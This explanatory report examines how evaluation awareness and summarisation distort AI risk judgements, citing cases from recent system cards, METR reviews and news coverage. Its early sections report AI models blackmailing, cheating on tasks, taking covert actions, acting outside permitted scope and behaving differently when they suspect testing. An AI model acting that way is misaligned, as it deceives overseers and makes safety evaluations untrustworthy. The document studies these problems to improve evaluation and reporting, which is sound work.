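A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently as a result. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity, which outsiders can't examine without special access.

The blackmail experiments gave an early sign of how much a model's belief that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the trials where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in an evaluation. This comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since whatever led the model to one belief may also have affected its behaviour.

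#### Two figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

Two reports on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, give very different figures for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic produced its figure. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

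AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A case in which the model considers this possibility, dismisses it and carries on as before would count towards AISI's figure but not Anthropic's.

The two organisations also used different scenarios and may have tested different versions, so the 53-point gap between their figures is not the share of cases in which Mythos 5.2 noticed the test but ignored it. Quoting the 96% as the share of tests that awareness distorted would overstate the problem, and quoting the 43% as the share in which the model suspected anything would understate it.

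#### The missing effect

cheema credits Anthropic with trying to measure awareness and with admitting that it lowers confidence in the results. The complaint is that the system card gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The 43% shows how often awareness was connected to a choice, but the choice might have been to behave better, to behave worse or just to remark on the test.

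An invented example shows why it matters whether test awareness makes harmful actions more or less likely. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 2% of audit transcripts, awareness influences 43% of the transcripts, and they are otherwise alike. The rate without awareness is about 3% if awareness makes harmful actions five times less likely, and about 0.7% if it makes them five times more likely. An analyst who assumed the fivefold reduction but used 96% instead of 43% would get almost 9%.

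In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line to tell it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, cheating by the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

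Google DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini acted unethically more often when it took a scenario to be a puzzle or a test of its abilities. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which recreated a real security incident, describes a similar case in which one model, GLM 5.2, concluded that it was in a constructed test of capabilities and then tried methods outside the permitted scope.

A model's guess about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the true purpose or a false one moved its performance substantially, in opposite directions.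 For these models and tests, a reader who assumed that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is would have corrected the scores in the wrong direction.

#### Spoiled data or a misreading

A model's awareness of being tested makes the data unreliable when it could change the behaviour in question and nobody can tell by how much. In AISI's simulated attacks, for example, Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also suspected an alignment evaluation much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. If the question was whether the newer models would behave better in real use, this was a measurement failure, and the researchers avoided an interpretation failure by reporting their uncertainty.

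If AISI had used the same scores to announce that newer models were safer and left out the awareness results, that would have been an interpretation failure. It would have been a measurement failure if the awareness had been hidden in internal activity that AISI could not read.

Testers can also misread bad behaviour by excusing it. A harmful action is weaker evidence about real-world behaviour when the model has correctly concluded that its surroundings are fake, but it still counts, because models also reach that conclusion when it is wrong. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI's agents also recognised a well-known test environment during the real incident that *OpenAI-HuggingFace* recreated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions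 as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

They made a partial exception for GPT-6 Astra. Because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, they left it out of their reconstruction of the incident. They kept its 32% result in the larger test but warned that the model might behave differently with real internet access. They also noted that its attacks still broke the rules it had been given.

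A model's awareness that it is being tested sometimes does little to undermine the test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview of the subject, Meta's Muse Spark named two evaluation groups in its reasoning, called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and took covert actions anyway. Awareness did not prevent the behaviour the testers were looking for, so they could still report it.

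Evaluators can estimate the effect of test awareness by changing it while keeping the task the same. They can add a sentence to the prompt, as peralice did, or use steering. Steering strengthens or weakens the internal activity linked to a belief, so that evaluators can check whether behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) notes that alignment tests of Claude Mythos Preview used steering, and argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to do the same. However, steering may change more than the intended belief. Comparing tests with real use, as OpenAI did, avoids that problem but is only possible after people have started using the model.

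Even a careful developer may fail to detect some cases in which a model is aware that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report, along with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

### Tests that steer training

Suppose a developer runs the same propensity tests on each version of a model in training, adjusts the training when a version fails, and releases the model only once it passes. Critics argue that passing is then weak evidence about the model's aims, because training may only have taught it to behave well in situations that resemble the tests.

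The formula for updating the odds from a test makes the objection more exact. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% chance that the model has bad aims. Suppose also that a model without bad aims would pass the tests 95% of the time, and a model with bad aims would pass 30% of the time. Passing then cuts the chance of bad aims to about 7%. If training against the tests raises the pass rate of a model with bad aims to 90%, passing cuts the chance only to about 19%. Failing would still be informative, but the training has made it less likely.

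In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to reduce scheming by training models to avoid covert actions, which then became much rarer. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25*, a review of recent research, reports that the improvement came partly from evaluation awareness, meaning the models' recognition that they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by one of the researchers, explains that this awareness rose even though they had removed examples that mentioned evaluations from part of the training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, also considers this danger in a section on contamination and "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it.

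The best reply is that a developer who finds a harmful tendency should fix it, and that the fix may work. Training could have lowered the 20% itself by giving the model better aims. The objection shows only that the old tests can no longer distinguish the two possibilities, not that the model is dangerous. Developers can look for other evidence in early versions of the model, from before anyone adjusted the training, because a model with hidden aims would probably have made some visible mistakes while it was less capable. Testers can also invent new scenarios in response to what the model does, which makes it harder for training to fit a fixed list.

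A stronger safeguard is to keep some tests out of training altogether, much as evaluators reserve some tasks when they tune a set-up. A reserved test keeps most of its value as long as the model passes it. Once the model fails and the developer changes the training in response, that test has also influenced training, and the developer needs a new one before making another claim about the model's aims. An auditor can check this only if the developer records which tests influenced training and when. If a report cites a passed test without that history, readers cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

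## Summarising results in reports, charts and headlines

Staff who interpret a result carefully can still publish a misleading account of it. A risk report condenses internal documents, an announcement condenses the risk report, and journalists condense the announcement. Each writer has to leave something out. To find out whether an omission matters, an auditor can put the summary next to its source and mark every change in:

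- the range around a number
- the conditions under which it holds
- the comparison behind it
- the doubts of the people who produced it

The auditor then asks whether the change could lead anyone relying on the summary to make a different decision. Often it could not. For example, rounding 30.2% to 30% does no harm unless a threshold lies between the two.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automating research must also be a plausible cause of the faster improvement.

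In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

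The public sentence would be true whether the speed-up was 1.97 or 1.2, so a reader who has only that sentence cannot tell whether Anthropic was almost at its threshold or far from it. Suppose the staff's best estimate was 1.97 and their uncertainty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%, or about 22% if they also believed that their method overstated the speed-up by 0.2. These uncertainties are invented, but either chance is high enough to matter to someone deciding whether to prepare for the threshold.

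Anthropic disclosed some of its doubt, writing of the verdict in its public report that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Better wording could not have fixed the part of the problem that was in the data, because the company's clearest evaluations had reached saturation, as The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

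The sentence still looks like an interpretation failure that understated the speed-up. Anthropic already had enough information to say that its estimate was close to 2, probably a little below, and might be above. In practice, this affected only whether the threshold had been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

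Anthropic changed its public position twice in November. It first wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports. In an amended filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy counts both expected and observed acceleration, so the August and November statements can both be accurate. A headline saying that Anthropic had observed a doubling would misreport the filing.

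### Six numbers about the same speed-up

METR published its own estimate on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and had interviewed about fifteen employees. The assessment, along with related statements by Anthropic, put several numbers into circulation that are easy to confuse:

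| Figure | What it measures | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| About 2× | METR's overall judgement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | That all of Anthropic's work is twice as fast |
| 1.9× | Growth in scores on Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | That the models are 1.9 times as capable |
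| 1.4× | METR's estimate when it includes models from all developers | Why Anthropic's own trend is steeper |
| About 80% | METR's guess at AI's share of the current acceleration | That AI does 80% of the research |
| About 12× | Staff members' estimate of how much faster they work with AI | That models are improving 12 times as fast |
| 8× | Code merged per day, relative to 2021–2024 | That Anthropic does eight times as much research |

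The 1.9× figure is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, scores rose in one year by about as much as they used to rise in two. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices.

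Those two ranges cover different kinds of uncertainty. The confidence interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score and takes the choice of models as given, as Brinsa points out. The wider range shows how the estimate changes when METR changes its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A summary that gave only 1.5 to 2.8 would therefore suggest that the data had ruled out a speed-up of 1.2, even though some reasonable analyses allow it.

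The figure of about 2× is a broader judgement based partly on evidence that METR could not publish. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3× or 3×, and its team was not unanimous. The estimate also depends on the comparison period. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, so double the rate in METR's comparison period is not necessarily double the threshold's baseline.

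The 1.4× figure has at least two possible explanations. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anyone who quotes only 1.4× to play down the acceleration, or only 1.9× to play it up, hides the disagreement between the two figures.

The 80% is a share of the increase in speed. If progress is now twice as fast as before, then on a simple reading AI added about 0.8 times the old rate, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR reported substantial uncertainty about this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

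#### How 12 times and 2 times can both be right

The 12× figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. Brinsa describes it as an average for October, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports estimates "as high as 12 times", which would make it a maximum. METR gave the polls little weight because people had not thought hard about their answers. Its trial with programmers had also found that people can overrate how much AI helps them.

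Even if the staff were right, faster researchers would not make models improve 12 times as fast. Researchers look for better algorithms, and Cotra points out that they need computing power to test their ideas. She uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

If the computing power follows its previous trend, multiplying labour by 12 speeds up algorithmic progress by √12, or about 3.5 times. Models also improve because developers train them with more computing power each year. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress through algorithms alone would require algorithmic progress to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. On the same assumptions, making algorithmic progress 3.5 times as fast would make overall progress only about 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast.

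The gain would then shrink as researchers used up the easier ideas. Cotra allows for this and estimates that sustaining a doubling might now take roughly a tenfold increase in labour, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Her estimate fits the staff poll surprisingly well, but this is weak confirmation because both numbers are rough and other assumptions would give a different answer.

Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that the 8× increase in code almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, also wrote that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. But he estimated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed. Quoting his estimate without the assumption about the code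 would make it sound much firmer than he did.

A staff poll is hard to interpret without its wording. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked the company to publish the question and how long people had spent answering it. Redwood suggested that if Anthropic did not think the survey meant much, it should say so or leave the number out.

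### From the assessment to the headline

News coverage of METR's assessment shows how quickly the conditions disappear. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, begin by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The table compares this opening with METR's finding:

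| Part of the finding | METR | Opening of the AP story | Could the change affect a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is faster | Improvement in capabilities on well-specified tasks | Development of AI systems | Yes, if the decision concerns open-ended work |
| Range | 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising | Left out | Yes, for a threshold of 2× |
| Comparison | March 2024 to October 2025 | A year ago | Probably not |
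| Doubt | "Likely", with high uncertainty | "Around" | Yes, if readers treat the figure as measured |

The reporters restored the condition about well-specified tasks later in the article, so someone who read all of it would have got a fairer account. But people are most likely to repeat the opening. Lack of space only partly excuses the omission, because EconoTimes specified "benchmark progress" in a headline.

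Experts also change details when they retell a result. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, gives the comparison period as the previous twelve months, although METR used 19. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR had presented those numbers as values that would not surprise it, which is a judgement with no stated probability. Neither slip changes the main message much, but a later writer who combined them would make a claim that looks precise and that METR never made.

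Coverage of the August risk report erred towards alarm as well as reassurance. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) accurately reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. However, The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. A reader of the Axios headline could easily think Anthropic had measured an increase in danger.

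The Next Web's headline is about 133 million conversations that contractors had with Anthropic's models during the eleven months when the filters against biological weapons were off. It leaves out what Anthropic found when it looked for harm. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

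The opposite headline, "Anthropic finds no misuse in 133 million chats", would be too reassuring. Staff read only 92 transcripts, so the conclusion depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic wrote that finding the gap made it more likely that other similar problems existed.

### What redaction prevents readers from checking

An auditor can check a summary against its source only if the source is available. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies move faster.

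If faster AI development is itself dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the risk that METR was trying to assess. This is a stronger reason for redaction than avoiding embarrassment. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a particular cut.

METR reduced the damage by listing the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, so readers know which parts of the argument they are taking on trust. The list included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, as Bot Mutiny reports. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) repeats METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters a great deal for forecasts, but Anthropic removed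 the analysis behind it.

Redaction also makes it hard to classify an error. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. If the 2× estimate is wrong, outsiders will not know whether the evidence was too weak to answer the question or METR misread it.

Readers can at least consider METR's incentives, which it disclosed. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures help readers decide how far to rely on METR's judgement, though they don't verify the estimate.

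A document without redactions may rest on less evidence. Anthropic removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), an October review of another part of the company's risk report. They described the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. METR's November team saw far more material, so it had more to leave out.

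Marked redactions are easier to deal with than changes in wording, because a blacked-out line shows readers that something is missing. Someone who read only the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", could not have known that the private version described exceeding a factor of 2 as plausible.

### Charts

A chart can mislead even when every point on it is correct, because the person drawing it chooses which points to include and what line to fit to them. METR's chart of AECI scores included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

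dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart without trend lines, with only public models, and with only one family of models. The forum user was concerned that METR's lines framed the data too strongly. One alternative combined a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models with a trend 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and it matched the data quite well. It supports a slower acceleration than METR's main estimate, although it is still an acceleration. Anyone looking only at the original chart might not realise that a jump could explain part of the rise.

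When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a chart in its presentation mislabelled how often the model behaved deceptively in coding tests. The chart gave GPT-5's rate as 50.0% and the older o3's as 47.4%, although GPT-5's bar was much shorter. OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. Someone who copied the chart's label would have reported a small increase in deception when the rate had fallen by about two thirds.

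The wrong label was an interpretation failure, because the correct number was already on record and OpenAI did not have to run the test again. The error made OpenAI's own model look worse than it was. Viewers could have caught it by checking each label against the height of its bar. If the designer had drawn the bar to match the wrong label, that check would not have revealed the error.

Many people misunderstand the vertical axis of METR's time-horizon graph. It shows the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human. METR has explained that this is not how long the model can work by itself. A model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or run for days without finishing it.

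A model completes tasks at its 50% time horizon only half the time, so it has a 12.5% chance of completing a project that consists of three independent tasks of that length. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also mainly in software and research, so a horizon of 16 hours does not mean that the model can replace a worker for two days.

The top of METR's time-horizon graph can mislead readers in either direction. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, the result was "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", according to The Decoder. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or longer. One success or failure among those five changes their pass rate by 20 percentage points, so METR does not give precise estimates above 16 hours. If a journalist plots an exact point there, it will look better supported than it is. If the points level off because the test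 has run out of hard tasks, readers may think that progress has slowed. The shortage of long tasks is a measurement failure, because METR needs new ones to find out how long Mythos Preview's horizon is. Reporting an exact figure would add an interpretation failure.

### Summaries written by AI

AI models now write many of the summaries from which people learn about AI safety tests. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and the OECD labels its text as AI-generated. It states that Anthropic would not release its internal Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. The Next Web's long article on the same risk report says only that Anthropic had no plans to release the model.

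The AI may have taken two facts that appeared close together, the raised risk rating and the unreleased model, and made one the cause of the other, inventing a safety decision. Readers might conclude that Model 2 was too dangerous to release, but The Next Web describes it as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and notes that it had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before deployment. Checking the numbers does not catch this kind of error, because the added claim is a reason. An auditor also has to check whether the source gives that reason.

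Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it made a broader claim than the original, for example by turning "the treatment helped patients in this study" into "the treatment helps patients". ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26–73% of cases. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

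The researchers also compared AI summaries with summaries by people and reported that the AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. This figure is an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so when the event is common, an odds ratio of this size is larger than the ratio of the two chances. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.2, or a chance of 55%, which is less than three times 20%. The study is good evidence that the models overgeneralised more than people did, but "nearly five times more likely" probably exaggerates the difference.

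Developers have since replaced the models in that study, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. In a newer test, mentioned earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted hidden code changes from 3.8% of its summaries of training sessions. That test measured whether the model omitted one important fact, while Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether models broadened a claim. A model could include every important fact and still state the conclusion too broadly, so comparing the two rates does not show that summaries have improved.

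AI can also find faults in summaries written by people. Before publishing the August risk report, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much. According to The Next Web, Claude called the section it reviewed largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when the company could have published a less detailed account.

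Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not have time to address them all in more detail. Claude was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, a conflict of interest it acknowledged. The review took 24 minutes, and outsiders cannot see the records Claude searched, so they do not know what it missed. Claude's specific objections are still useful because someone with access to those records can check each one.

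## How often each kind of failure occurs

No published study seems to have measured how many unsupported judgements about AI risk come from bad data and how many from misreading the data. The nearest evidence comes from outside reviews of a few risk reports and from audits of AI research papers. Neither gives a rate that applies to risk judgements in general.

### Why well-known cases cannot give a rate

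The cases described so far, from Meta's cybersecurity tests to the mislabelled GPT-5 chart, prove that both kinds of failure happen, but counting them would not show which is more common. Somebody noticed each case and found it worth writing about. Hardly anyone writes about system card claims that turn out to be sound, so nobody can calculate how often claims fail.

A list of cases also distorts the balance between the two kinds, because they are not equally easy to discover. Anyone can catch an exaggerated headline by reading the document behind it, but catching a broken tool may take transcripts that only the developer has. This bias follows a simple formula:

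share among known cases = θ × d_I / ( θ × d_I + (1 − θ) × d_M )

Here θ is the true share of failures that are interpretation failures, d_I is the chance that an interpretation failure becomes known, and d_M is the same chance for a measurement failure. Suppose there are 50 failures of each kind, and 30% of the interpretation failures but only 10% of the measurement failures become known. Then 15 interpretation failures and 5 measurement failures are known, so interpretation failures make up 75% of known cases but only 50% of all failures.

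The bias could also run the other way, because anyone can check a public benchmark for errors in its answer key, while a misreading in a private memo may never leave the company. Motives also affect which errors people look for. Critics of AI companies look for claims that understate danger, and people who think the fears are exaggerated look for claims that overstate it.

### METR's claim ratings

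METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a systematic count, because METR rates the major claims in a report whether or not it finds fault with them. Its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists 15 claims. Two are overall conclusions, nine concern particular ways the model could do harm, and four concern the model's goals and abilities in general.

METR gives each claim three ratings. The rating for analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the report presents the strength of its evidence realistically. The rating for adequacy of information covers whether the report explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that Anthropic could easily fill. The third rating is METR's own view of the claim, which may draw on evidence from outside the report.

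METR used nearly the same scheme in two other reviews. One is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The other is its May 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. The table counts the ratings in each, with two versions of the March review:

| Review | Claims | Significant issue with rigour | Significant issue with information | METR's own view |
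|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 16 | 3 | 3 (1 claim not rated) | 14 agree, 2 mostly agree |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6, report of 11 February | 15 | 8 | 0 (1 claim not rated) | 9 agree, 5 mostly agree, 1 uncertain |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6, report of 3 March | 15 | 7 | 0 (1 claim not rated) | 10 agree, 4 mostly agree, 1 uncertain |
| May 2026, automated research, updated review | 5 | 3 | 0 (3 claims not rated) | 4 agree, 1 uncertain |

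METR's categories do not match the distinction between measurement and interpretation failures, so the later March count of seven issues of rigour and none of information does not mean there were seven interpretation failures and no measurement failures.

A report can explain its evidence clearly and still have too little of it. One of the seven claims was that Opus 4.6 has limits on how well it can reason opaquely and carry out long plans. METR rated the information sufficient but found a significant issue with rigour because Anthropic had not directly measured opaque reasoning with strong elicitation, which is a measurement failure. Conversely, the original version of the May review (METR, 2026) listed an interpretation failure under adequacy of information, namely the survey answer that Anthropic had miscounted as a "no".

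The seven claims also overlap. METR marked down three of the eight pathways to harm because it judged that Anthropic's alignment tests were not sensitive enough. It made much the same objection to the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from those tests. Four of the seven marks therefore come largely from one weakness, and a count of independent faults would be much lower.

Sorting the seven by remedy gives very different results from the ratings. Five of them, including the four that share a weakness, need new data at least in part. Another concerns whether the conclusion extends to similar models. METR wanted Anthropic to add an assumption that no other major developer uses Claude at scale, which mostly requires a change to the text. The last is the overall conclusion, which depends on the others. This sorting is rough, because Anthropic could also have answered some of the objections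 by claiming less.

METR agreed or mostly agreed with six of the seven claims and was uncertain about the other, so none of the seven ratings means that it thought a claim was false. In METR's scheme, a significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion. METR did not use its stronger label, "critical", in any of these reviews.

#### Comparing the reviews

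The share of claims with rigour issues rose from 3 of 16 in October 2025 to 7 of 15 in March 2026. Part of the rise may reflect how METR applied one objection rather than worse reasoning by Anthropic. In both reviews, METR worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment tests. In October it marked down only the general claim that relied on those tests, while in March it also marked down three pathways. The models and METR's reviewers may have changed as well.

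The counts also depend on when METR makes them. Anthropic revised its sabotage report after seeing METR's comments, and the number of claims with rigour issues fell from 8 to 7 within three weeks. An earlier draft of the October 2025 review had 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version had 3 and 9. Risk reports that no outsider comments on before publication may have more faults than these tables indicate.

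Adding up the final versions gives rigour issues in 13 of 36 claims, but that total has no clear meaning because all the reports came from one company, which had agreed to the reviews, and some claims appear in more than one report. METR also chose the five claims in the May review itself, as the main pillars of the argument.

### Counts from AI research papers

Two large audits of research papers have counted problems similar to the failures discussed here, but neither concerns judgements about risk. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and found 18,574. They estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

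The tested models were often much weaker than the best available. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the strongest public model at the time of the test, a wider gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. A paper that tests an old model and concludes in its abstract that AI cannot diagnose patients may involve both kinds of failure, because the test does not measure what current AI can do and the conclusion is broader than the results support.

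The 52.5% is still not an error rate, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not check which abstracts were wrong. They note that a claim can be true even if it is based on models far from the frontier. For example, if an old model can pass an exam, the broad claim "AI can pass this exam" is probably true. An old model's failure, however, is weak evidence about newer models.

A smaller study, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), did separate two kinds of failure that need different remedies. It examined papers that nine AI agents wrote about fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers had passed an integrity check, and commentators tended to describe such failures as invented results. The researchers hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers and compared them with the agents' own files.

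About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. These resemble interpretation failures, because the writer could have corrected the sentence by checking existing records. The rest had no source in the files, so keeping those claims would have required new work. A quick automated check that searched the files for each number wrongly accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones.

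The figure of four in five is not a reliable estimate for risk reports, which people write under scrutiny from colleagues and lawyers. But the study shows that auditors with the underlying files can measure such a split claim by claim.

### How an audit could measure the split

An audit of AI risk judgements would need a random sample of claims, two people to classify each one, fresh readers of the evidence and some new test runs. Researchers in medicine, psychology and neuroscience have tried most of these methods. The failure rates they found do not apply to AI, but their study designs are useful.

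#### Choosing the claims

Auditors first need a sampling frame, a complete list of the claims they will sample from. To decide which claims belong on it, they could use the definition in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which covers published assertions about the safety, controllability or societal risk of highly capable general-purpose models if they are likely to inform governance, standards or purchasing. Examples include claims that a model has not crossed a threshold, that safeguards are adequate and that the remaining risk is low.

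The auditors could collect every such claim from one year's system cards, risk reports and announcements, but they would have to decide what counts as one claim. The contents page of Anthropic's August 2026 report lists eight main claims about misaligned models, two of which have four subclaims each. That makes 8 claims if the auditors count only the main claims, 14 if they count only the lowest level, and 16 if they count everything. The lowest level is the better choice because counting everything would count one bad subclaim twice. A limit on claims per document would keep the longest reports from dominating the sample.

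Even one section can contain conclusions that deserve different verdicts. In that report's section on automated research, METR accepted the conclusion about catastrophic risk but doubted the one about the threshold. An auditor who treated the section as one claim would have to give both conclusions the same code.

Developers mostly publish reassuring claims, so the errors in a sample taken only from their documents would mostly understate danger. To find errors that overstate it, auditors would also have to sample claims that a model is dangerous, from evaluators, critics and news reports. They should report the two samples separately, because the results of a combined sample would depend on how many claims of each kind they chose to include.

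For *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (2010), Boutron and colleagues selected 72 medical trials whose main result was not statistically significant, which made the interpretations easy to judge. They found spin, meaning wording that presents a treatment as beneficial despite such a result, in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and in 18% of the titles.

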